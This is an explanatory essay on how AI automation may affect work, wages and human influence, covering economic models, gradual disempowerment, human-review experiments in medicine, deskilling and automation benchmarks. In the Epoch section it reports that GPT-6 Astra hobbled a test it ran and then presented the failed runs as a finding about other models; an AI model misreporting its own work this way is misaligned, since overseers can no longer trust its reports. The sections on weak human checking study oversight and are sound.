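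If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the human ones hold their value. The economist Michael Kremer described a well-known case in his 1993 *O-ring theory*, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that when every step has to go well, the qualities of the steps multiply. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time, the product comes out right about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 60%.

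Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When machines take over some of them, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. If machines took over nine of ten tasks, the worker might spend a whole 40-hour week on the tenth, and because the qualities of the tasks multiply, doing it well makes the other nine worth more. Labour income can therefore rise under partial automation. They conclude that indices that simply add up a job's automatable tasks overstate how many people will lose their work.

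They also find that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm may profit from automating several tasks at once even if automating any one alone would be unprofitable. A step done by humans can stay valuable for years and then be automated along with the steps around it. Telephone operators' work was so closely connected to the rest of the business that automatic switching was at first profitable only in large markets. It spread as the equipment improved and service areas grew, and it eventually eliminated what EIG's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* describes as one of the most common jobs for American women.

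### Why people can lose steps they do better

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why the usual advice to workers, to specialise in what they do better than AI, may not protect them. In the paper's model, a person has to check AI output before passing it to a human step, but consecutive AI steps need only one check, at the end. Giving a middle step to a person breaks the chain and adds another check.

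Suppose a report has three stages, AI does the first and last reliably, and any check takes 30 minutes. A person can do the middle stage in 20 minutes. Considered alone, that stage should go to the person, because checking the AI's version would take longer than doing the work. But if the person does it, the whole report takes 80 minutes of human time, 20 for the work and 60 for two checks. If AI does all three stages, the report needs only one check. Even if the AI gets the middle stage wrong one time in five, and all three stages then have to be rerun and checked again, the report takes an average of 37.5 minutes of human time.

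Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in existing records of how people use AI. They found that the steps AI performs do cluster, and that AI is more likely to perform a given kind of step in workflows where it also performs the neighbouring steps. The evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't prove that firms reason this way. For most occupations, nobody had recorded the order of the tasks, so the researchers had a language model generate it. They got similar results from business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves.

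The model also implies that better AI may change little until it passes a threshold, and then make much longer chains worthwhile. A firm that still has people at every stage may therefore be close to removing most of them. Each check it drops to save time also removes a point at which somebody could stop the process. The model assumes that somebody must verify the end of every chain, so at least one person remains. A firm that trusted its AI enough could drop that last check as well.

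### Wages on the way to full automation

Workers can earn more even when their share of the economy's output falls. If automation raises output from 100 to 150 and cuts their share from 60% to 50%, their earnings rise from 60 to 75. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy there is a labour share at which wages are highest. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are still above that share, so more automation should raise wages there. They also estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

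Below that point the effect reverses, so their result is no reassurance about an economy where labour's share approaches zero. The model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a similar turning point. AI reduces labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but wages still rise unless the elasticity exceeds a second, higher threshold.

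Kulveit and colleagues draw on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh to sketch how wages could rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last one. The person with the last five hours of work earns a premium only while few others can do it. As automation spreads, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, which can eliminate the premium even though no machine can yet do the work. High wages during the transition are therefore weak evidence about how it will end.

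### When AI can do everything

The best-known reason to expect work for people even then is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version in which advanced AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, but might still benefit from trading with people.

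Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 translations or 20 legal briefs, while a person can produce two translations or one brief. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five translations to write a brief, while the person gives up only two. If the person writes one brief instead of the AI, the AI has three minutes free and produces five more translations. Subtracting the two translations the person gave up leaves a gain of three, so it is worth employing the person.

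The example also puts a ceiling on the wage. An hour of the person's work saves three minutes of the AI's, so nobody will pay more for that hour than the price of three minutes of AI time. If an hour of AI time costs $100, the ceiling is $5. If it costs $10, the ceiling is 50 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees people useful work but not a living wage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people may have no advantage worth a subsistence wage.

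In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the long-run effects of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) on a whole economy. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of valuable work given enough computing resources, or *compute*, and that compute grows without limit. In his model, *bottleneck work*, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, has to expand for growth to continue, or else its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing while *supplementary work*, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, stays at a fixed level. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which makes AI systems.

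In this model AI eventually enters all bottleneck work. If people kept some of it to themselves, that part would stay the same size while everything else grew with the supply of compute, and it would hold back the whole economy. The return to using compute there would rise until somebody did so. In the case where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + Σ *CH*),

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *A* is what a unit of it produces, *H* is the number of people with a given skill, and *C* is the compute needed to replace one of them. Human skill no longer multiplies what machines can do and is just added to it, as if each person were a few extra computers. Wages settle at *AC*, the value of the compute that a person saves.

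Labour's share of income is then at most the human part of the bracket divided by the whole, and it falls towards zero as *Q* grows. To suggest the scale, Restrepo uses estimates that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. All the world's computers can now perform about 10^21, and might reach 10^54 in the distant future. At the lowest brain estimate, compute would have to grow about 8,000-fold to equal eight billion people. After that, the human share would shrink quickly. These figures are a rough guide, because nobody knows whether a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do the same job.

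In Restrepo's model, wages stay positive and on average exceed those before AGI, because compute always has other uses. However, the model's only inputs are labour and compute, so people and machines don't compete for scarce land. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and then a wage that looks adequate might not pay for food and housing.

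The model also does not predict full automation. In the model, machines can do all work, but using them for all supplementary work may not be worth the cost. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, Restrepo suggests that future growth may not depend on a large part of the work people do now, and that this part "may never be automated". People keep those jobs because their labour is too cheap to be worth replacing. This counts against the claim that machines will eventually do all work.

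Bottleneck work could also stay partly human if compute stopped growing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people remain in an essential physical job if replacing them would take more compute than the economy will ever have. The proof is straightforward, but the condition is demanding, because replacing the workers in a single occupation would have to take more compute than all the world's computers could provide.

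Other models give different results. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys work in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse, and growth explodes or runs into bottlenecks. It calls the outcomes "radically assumption-sensitive". Economic theory can therefore identify the conditions under which people stop being needed, but it cannot show that those conditions will hold.

### Goals that form by taking part

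These models all assume that somebody already knows what the work is for. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) question this in *The Boundaries of Automation* and ask why people might still take part if AI had no weaknesses left. They put little weight on abilities that only people have, such as tasting a new food product, because machines may find other ways to get the same result. People may also value taking part for its own sake, like a student who works through a proof to learn, or they may have to take part because they answer for the outcome, like a physician who authorises a treatment.

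Their main argument concerns what they call *target emergence*. In some activities, people don't know what would count as success until they have seen and compared some attempts. For example, someone asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realises that they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. They formed that preference by looking at the pictures, rather than having it all along and failing to express it.

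Fourati and colleagues give two reasons why even a good AI might not be able to predict where the person would end up and produce the café at once. The first is that small errors build up over a long exchange. A system with a 90% chance of predicting each step exactly would get all of 20 steps right only 12% of the time. This reason is the weaker one, since many different routes may lead to a café the customer would like. The second is that the person might reject even a correct prediction, because they had not made the comparisons that would have led them to want it. The AI could try to persuade them with a good explanation, but if the explanation changed what they wanted, they would still be taking part, though in a shorter process.

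This makes the theory hard to refute but also weakens it. If one persuasive conversation counts as participation, people can keep participating while doing almost nothing. The person who has to participate is also the customer, who is not paid. For example, a café owner who works out a design with an AI system no longer hires a designer. Fourati and colleagues accept that AI can carry out the work once the goal is settled, and that tasks with clear goals, such as transcribing speech, need little participation. They have proposed ways to study target emergence but have not yet measured how common it is.

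They also warn that AI may steer people towards a narrow set of goals, which those people then adopt as their own. The theory gives a good reason for someone to be present while a goal is forming, but this is not enough for meaningful human control if the system chooses which options the person sees.

### Is the direction of AI a choice?

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, dispute the assumption that AI naturally develops towards replacing people. They see full automation as one direction among several and blame the emphasis on it partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. They want researchers to build "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that people can step in. They suggest that if open-source software had never existed, companies might have trained AI to produce finished programs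 that nobody could read, and it would have replaced programmers instead of helping them. They also want agents that respond quickly, because nobody can hold a conversation with an agent that takes 20 minutes to give each answer.

In terms of the model by Demirer and colleagues, both proposals would reduce the time it takes to include a person in the middle of a chain, because people could check intermediate work more easily. But as Unger and Narayanan acknowledge, companies are already recording how people work to train AI that replaces them, and white box agents would need the same kind of data.

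Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, has argued for years that markets choose the direction of technology badly. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) wrote that as automation gets further ahead, investing in it becomes more profitable, at the expense of technologies that create new work for people. The market can therefore favour automation because of earlier investment, even if another approach would have served society better. In a 2026 essay, Acemoglu also blames the business models of large technology companies, which earn money from corporate software and advertising. According to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), he wants policies that create demand for tools that help workers and show that such tools can succeed.

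Businesses often say they must automate to stay competitive, but Acemoglu and his co-author Simon Johnson point out that firms in countries where labour has more power choose differently and still compete globally. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Joshua Gans agrees with part of their argument and calls this point a compelling case against inevitability. It is good evidence about past technologies, which left plenty for people to do, but weaker evidence about AI that could do the whole job, because keeping people might then cost much more.

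Acemoglu proposes confining AI to safe domains. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, thinks this would discourage discovery and leave experimentation to a few people. He thinks society can deal with AI's faults as they appear, as it does with people's faults. Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions should direct a technology this important and that leaving it to experts is dangerous, which in effect answers the worry about control by a few. Gans's approach works for mistakes that people can notice and undo, but it is riskier for a change like the loss of a whole profession's skills, which may be hard to reverse by the time anyone has learned from it.

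EIG, an American think tank, considers steering AI very hard and risky, and notes that the officials who award research grants do not ask how a technology will affect the demand for labour. *Steering technological progress* finds that steering becomes more worthwhile as technology starts to devalue labour, but that beyond a certain point steering loses its effect and governments do better to redistribute income. People may therefore be able to slow their replacement or change its course for a time, but they would need other sources of income if it happens anyway.

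### Losing influence without a rebellion

Redistribution could solve the problem of income, but it depends on governments continuing to respond to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, boycotting and striking. They also have a less visible influence because economies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services.

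Under *gradual disempowerment*, people lose this influence as AI takes over their roles, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation, which makes them richer still. In the milder version, people remain prosperous but have less and less say in decisions. In the more extreme version, they can no longer afford basic necessities, even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

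The argument is right that relying on redistribution has a weakness, because a government that pays everyone an income can also stop paying it. But it does not show that the need for labour alone keeps governments responsive. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete for their votes. However, retired people live in societies that still depend on workers, including their own children, and no country has yet had to manage without that dependence.

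Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios are onlookers and feedback only makes matters worse, whereas in real societies people interpret what is happening, organise and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that skilled professionals may organise more effectively than earlier workers did, and that the outcome will differ by place. The European Union, for instance, has stronger social protection than the United States, and China's government can control how companies use AI.

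These are good reasons to doubt a single smooth path to worldwide disempowerment, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues reply that strikes lose their force once employers can use AI instead. Workers who do the last five hours of a process can stop all of it by striking, but only until those hours are automated. If they want protections that last beyond that point, they would have to get them into law before then.

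## Experiments: does a person in the process improve or control the result?

Demirer and colleagues assume that a person checks the end of every chain of AI steps. How useful that check is depends on its purpose. Such a person, called a *human in the loop*, may be there to improve the results on average or to stop a bad result before it does harm, and someone can do one of these jobs well and the other badly.

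Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share *p* of them right. A reviewer then overturns a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. The share of final answers that are right is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

so the reviewer improves the results only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who catches half its errors can afford to overturn about 5.6% of its right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the allowance shrinks to 0.5%. As the AI gets better, the same reviewer finds it harder to help.

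Control depends on *c*, the share of errors the person catches. A reviewer who catches half the errors of the 90% system but overturns a tenth of its right answers lowers the score to 86%. That person may still be worth employing if the errors they stop would have done far more harm than the ones they introduce. A reviewer who approves everything keeps the score at 90% but has no control over the result.

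### People, AI and both together

To find out whether a person improves the result, researchers have to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the pair beats the person but not the AI, an employer who cares only about the result would do better to use the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

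The shortfall came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, where it was 0.27. In tasks such as writing text or making images, the combination was 0.19 ahead, but with only 34 comparisons that gain could be due to chance. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI.

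One research team ran two of the tasks with the same screen layout and equally accurate AIs. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, while people who are bad at it cannot and so overrule the AI in the wrong places.

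Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers. The 420 papers, nearly all of them new, contained 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people alone, with an average gain of 0.53 from using AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working without it. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the person and AI together scored, on average, 0.35 below the better of the two working alone. This shortfall is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference is not evidence that teamwork has become worse.

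Newer experiments make the encouraging part of the 2024 result less certain. In the earlier experiments, when people were better than the AI, people working with it clearly did better than people alone, and so better than either alone. In the newer ones, people gained a great deal from an AI stronger than themselves but often little from a weaker one. This gives some support to the doubts of Fourati and colleagues about relying on abilities that only people have.

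People may help more by doing a separate part of the task than by making the final decision. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its output and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. By 2026 more experiments had used this design, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. They warn that this is a correlation. Researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks that were easy to divide. A firm that gives people only the parts they do best will also have to change the division whenever the AI improves.

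### Trials in medicine

The sharpest contrast between a strong AI and the small gain from using it comes from a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

Later trials found larger gains. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 736 questions, about 16 each, both unaided and with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomised trial that 76 physicians completed, using either the internet alone or the internet and a model called RaDaR. The group with RaDaR was more accurate,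 but still right only about half the time. Both the models and the questions differed from those in the GPT-4 trial, so it is hard to tell which change made the help more useful.

The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, provides evidence from ordinary clinical work on a much larger scale. In the trial, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by two people, the standard method, or with AI support. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and did 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screenings, which a programme would ideally have caught, were no more common with AI support. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It shows that a hospital can remove a large share of human checking from a well-defined task without finding fewer cancers, as long as people keep part of it.

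In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an AI system screened for eye disease without a specialist's review. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients who didn't have the disease. Both rates met the targets American regulators had set beforehand.

Microsoft's study, which *Science* published in October 2026, compares AI alone with physicians alone in harder cases. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinicians who together decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revise their diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency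 cases, it reports scores of 80% for the system and 47% for physicians.

These are large differences, and the step-by-step format is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, said in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But the cases were simulations, so nobody's health depended on the diagnosis, and the journal selects unusual cases. The physicians were generalists working alone, without the specialists a hospital doctor would consult on such a case. The scores also don't show how well a physician working with the system would do. Microsoft's next study, at a Boston hospital, will use real patients, but it too will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

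Another team, from Harvard Medical School and the same hospital, gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients at three stages, from arrival to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
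| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosis from written cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Complex journal cases (MAI-DxO) | 36% | 83% | not compared |
| Emergency cases (MAI-DxO) | 47% | 80% | not compared |

### Can the person catch the machine's errors?

A physician who always follows an accurate AI will score well but never stop any of its mistakes. To measure control, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

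The study of 46 physicians allows this, because it recorded what they would have answered without help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64% of the time. When the model's citations supported its answer, physicians accepted 77% of correct advice and resisted 35% of incorrect advice. Otherwise, they accepted 34% of correct advice and resisted 92% of incorrect advice. The wrong answers with supporting citations may also have been more plausible than the other wrong answers. Even so, most physicians who saw a wrong answer with a supporting citation gave up an answer that had been right.

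Citations can therefore improve the result and weaken control at the same time. Suppose that when only one of the physician or the model is right, it is the model four times out of five. At the rates above, physicians would end up right in 69% of these cases when the citations supported the model's answer and in 46% when they did not. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would recommend citations, even though physicians would stop about a third of the model's errors instead of nine in ten.

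Other forms of explanation may have a similar effect. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Neither result shows whether people became better at judging the advice or just more willing to take it, which is the important difference for control.

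In the rare-disease trial, physicians who used RaDaR were right more often, but when they were wrong, they were more often highly confident. A colleague who relies on a doctor's hesitation as a signal to look again would get that signal less often.

Experiments that deliberately present wrong advice support the same conclusion. Sánchez reports that people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice misled even physicians trained to use AI. He rates this evidence as weaker than the evidence that AI helps, because it comes from single studies, some of them simulations or trials without the right comparison group. It shows that automation bias occurs among trained professionals, but not how often it occurs in a working hospital.

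People also reject AI output that is correct. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that doctors examining the bowel sometimes dismiss valid alerts, so they often do worse than the AI would alone. It lists fatigue and time pressure among the influences on their decisions. Time pressure probably favours whichever response takes less work. A reviewer can accept a finished answer from the AI in a second, but to reject it they need to work out a better one. When an alert interrupts a procedure, ignoring it is quicker. More time would help people avoid both accepting wrong answers and ignoring valid alerts, but organisations often introduce AI to save time.

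Even a patient reviewer cannot see some errors. An outside evaluation found that a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performed poorly. Given one patient who had sepsis and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the right one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Staff had not detected the problem in routine use. A clinician sees one patient at a time, and any single wrong prediction looks like bad luck. The pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of predictions with what happened. Having a person approve each output therefore offers little protection against such faults, and periodic audits offer much more.

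Reviewing an agent's work is likely to be harder than any of these tasks. The physicians judged one answer at a time, in a field they had trained in for years. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it reports, and an early mistake can affect every later step even if the final report reads well.

### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to expect people to become worse at intervening as machines improve. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when something happens that the designers did not foresee. The operator therefore has to make the hardest interventions, usually when the plant is already behaving strangely.

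Automation also takes away the practice an operator needs to be able to step in. Manual skills and knowledge of how a plant responds both fade without use. Bainbridge pointed out that operators of newly automated plants could still step in because they had once run such plants by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Watching is hard too, since even motivated people cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can follow, or uses more information than a person can, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

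She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever get to practise. Firms have a strong reason to spend less, since training people to take over from a machine looks most wasteful when the machine hardly ever fails. Wiener feared that people would understand a fast machine too late. Her argument makes that problem worse, because people who rarely practise might understand less of the machine each year.

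Doctors now call the loss of skill through reduced independent practice *deskilling*, and *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* lists automation bias as one of its mechanisms. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In one randomised trial, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with AI, compared with 40.4% without it.

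In a Polish study from 2025, 19 doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after. If AI caused the fall, doctors who relied on it had become worse at the job they would need to do if it failed.

The study cannot establish that, because it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed at the clinics over the same period could have contributed. The second group of patients might have had fewer adenomas to find, although *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that known differences between the patients and procedures should have raised the rate. A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether the effect would last or a few weeks of unaided work would reverse it.

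*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, so the AI neither helped nor measurably harmed their performance. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last rate was no better than the first, so these doctors had not learned from using the AI.

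The Norwegian trial is the better test because it followed the same doctors throughout and the researchers planned it for this purpose. It does not rule out some deskilling, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had also performed an average of only 181 procedures each with AI, and years of daily use could have different effects.

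Neither study fully tests Bainbridge's argument, which concerned people who no longer do the work at all. A doctor using AI in a colonoscopy still steers the camera and looks at the screen, and so keeps practising most of the skill. On current evidence, it is reasonable to plan for some loss of skill, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how much.

### From the laboratory to the organisation

An experimenter knows the right answers and can count the errors a participant missed, but few organisations can do this. A bank that never learns which loans it should have refused, or learns only years later, cannot tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. Errors are also more common in experiments, because researchers need enough of them to measure, and a reviewer who sees a wrong answer in every fifth case stays suspicious. When only one case in a thousand is wrong, reviewers have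 trouble staying alert, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

Other differences may favour real workplaces. Participants in an experiment risk little by being careless, while a doctor who misses a cancer has to face the patient. Professionals can also ask a colleague, look something up or wait a day. Experimental results should therefore not be treated as an upper limit on what people can do. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangements researchers study may not be typical of how people use AI outside the laboratory. Their analyses of performance also do not cover long-term effects on skills or organisations.

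Experiments also nearly always give the participant the final say and let them overrule the AI without penalty, whereas organisations have to decide how much authority a reviewer gets. At work, a reviewer may have a quota, a manager who asks for a justification of every rejection, or no authority to stop the process. Sánchez notes that responsibility for an AI-assisted decision can be spread across the developer, the organisation that deployed the system and the person using it, whereas an identifiable doctor is responsible for an unaided diagnosis. Someone who catches an error but cannot act on it does not provide meaningful human control, even if they would have done well in an experiment.

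An organisation that relies on human review could test it by slipping known errors into the reviewers' normal work, at the normal pace, and counting how many they notice and how many they stop.

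## Work records and forecasts: how much already runs without people

Researchers measure automation by testing what AI can finish alone, studying how much work people hand over to it, and looking for changes in employment. In November 2026, the best AI system completed about 40% of the real freelance projects in one test set to a professional standard, but studies from the United States, France and Canada found no general loss of jobs to AI.

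### Freelance projects

The strictest test is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, runs it with Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI. The index's 240 projects came from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and include architecture, animation and data analysis (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files and has to deliver finished work without human help. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the project counts as automated only if at least two think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

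In October 2025 the best agent managed this for 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The rise reflects more generous test conditions as well as better models. At the launch, each agent could spend $30 on computing per project. By July the cap was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours. The organisers had also added a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out.

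These caps allow a rough estimate of the cost. At $150 an attempt, a client would have spent up to $949 on Fable 5 for each project it completed acceptably, or up to $363 at Fable 5.2's success rate. The freelancers charged an average of $633 but a median of only $200, so the AI would be cheaper for large projects but often more expensive for small ones. The client would also have to check which attempts succeeded.

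That last step is difficult to automate. In July the Center for AI Safety reported on an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge ranked two newer models correctly but accepted far too much of their work. It accepted 18.8% of projects by Claude Opus 4.8, while human evaluators accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D file, and AI judges often could not operate the software well enough.

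The index leaves out work that requires talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work whose success takes months to judge, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Each project starts from a finished brief, so a person has already decided what they want. Fourati and colleagues expect people to keep that part of the work.

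Tasks from inside an organisation have proved harder. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. That was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the outputs if an employee had submitted them. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so that 22% of the runs produced nothing, and then presented this as a finding about the models. When Epoch tested newer systems, including Fable 5.2, none met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

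The institute had removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The institute now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will tend to understate how much has been automated, so its score should be read together with the list of removed tasks.

### The length of a task

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, runs each AI agent on them six times, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and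 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which means the test can no longer reliably measure the best models.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone, since agents usually finish much faster. It doesn't mean that an agent can replace two hours of an employee's day, because the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire who knows nothing about the project. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

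A model with a 50% average success rate may still complete some tasks every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed group. A firm that knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could automate them fully.

Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, AI did no worse on projects that took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Anthropic, however, found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer. The two results come from different mixes of work, and neither supports using a time horizon to predict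 when a given occupation will disappear.

### What people hand over

The records of AI companies show what customers ask AI to do, which tests of its abilities do not measure. Anthropic sorts uses of Claude into *automation*, in which the user delegates a task and has little further involvement, and *augmentation*, in which the user and Claude work together, for instance when the user is learning something or wants a draft checked. In September 2025 it reported that automation accounted for 77% of the use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. The difference is not surprising, because a business usually writes such software so that nobody has to type each request.

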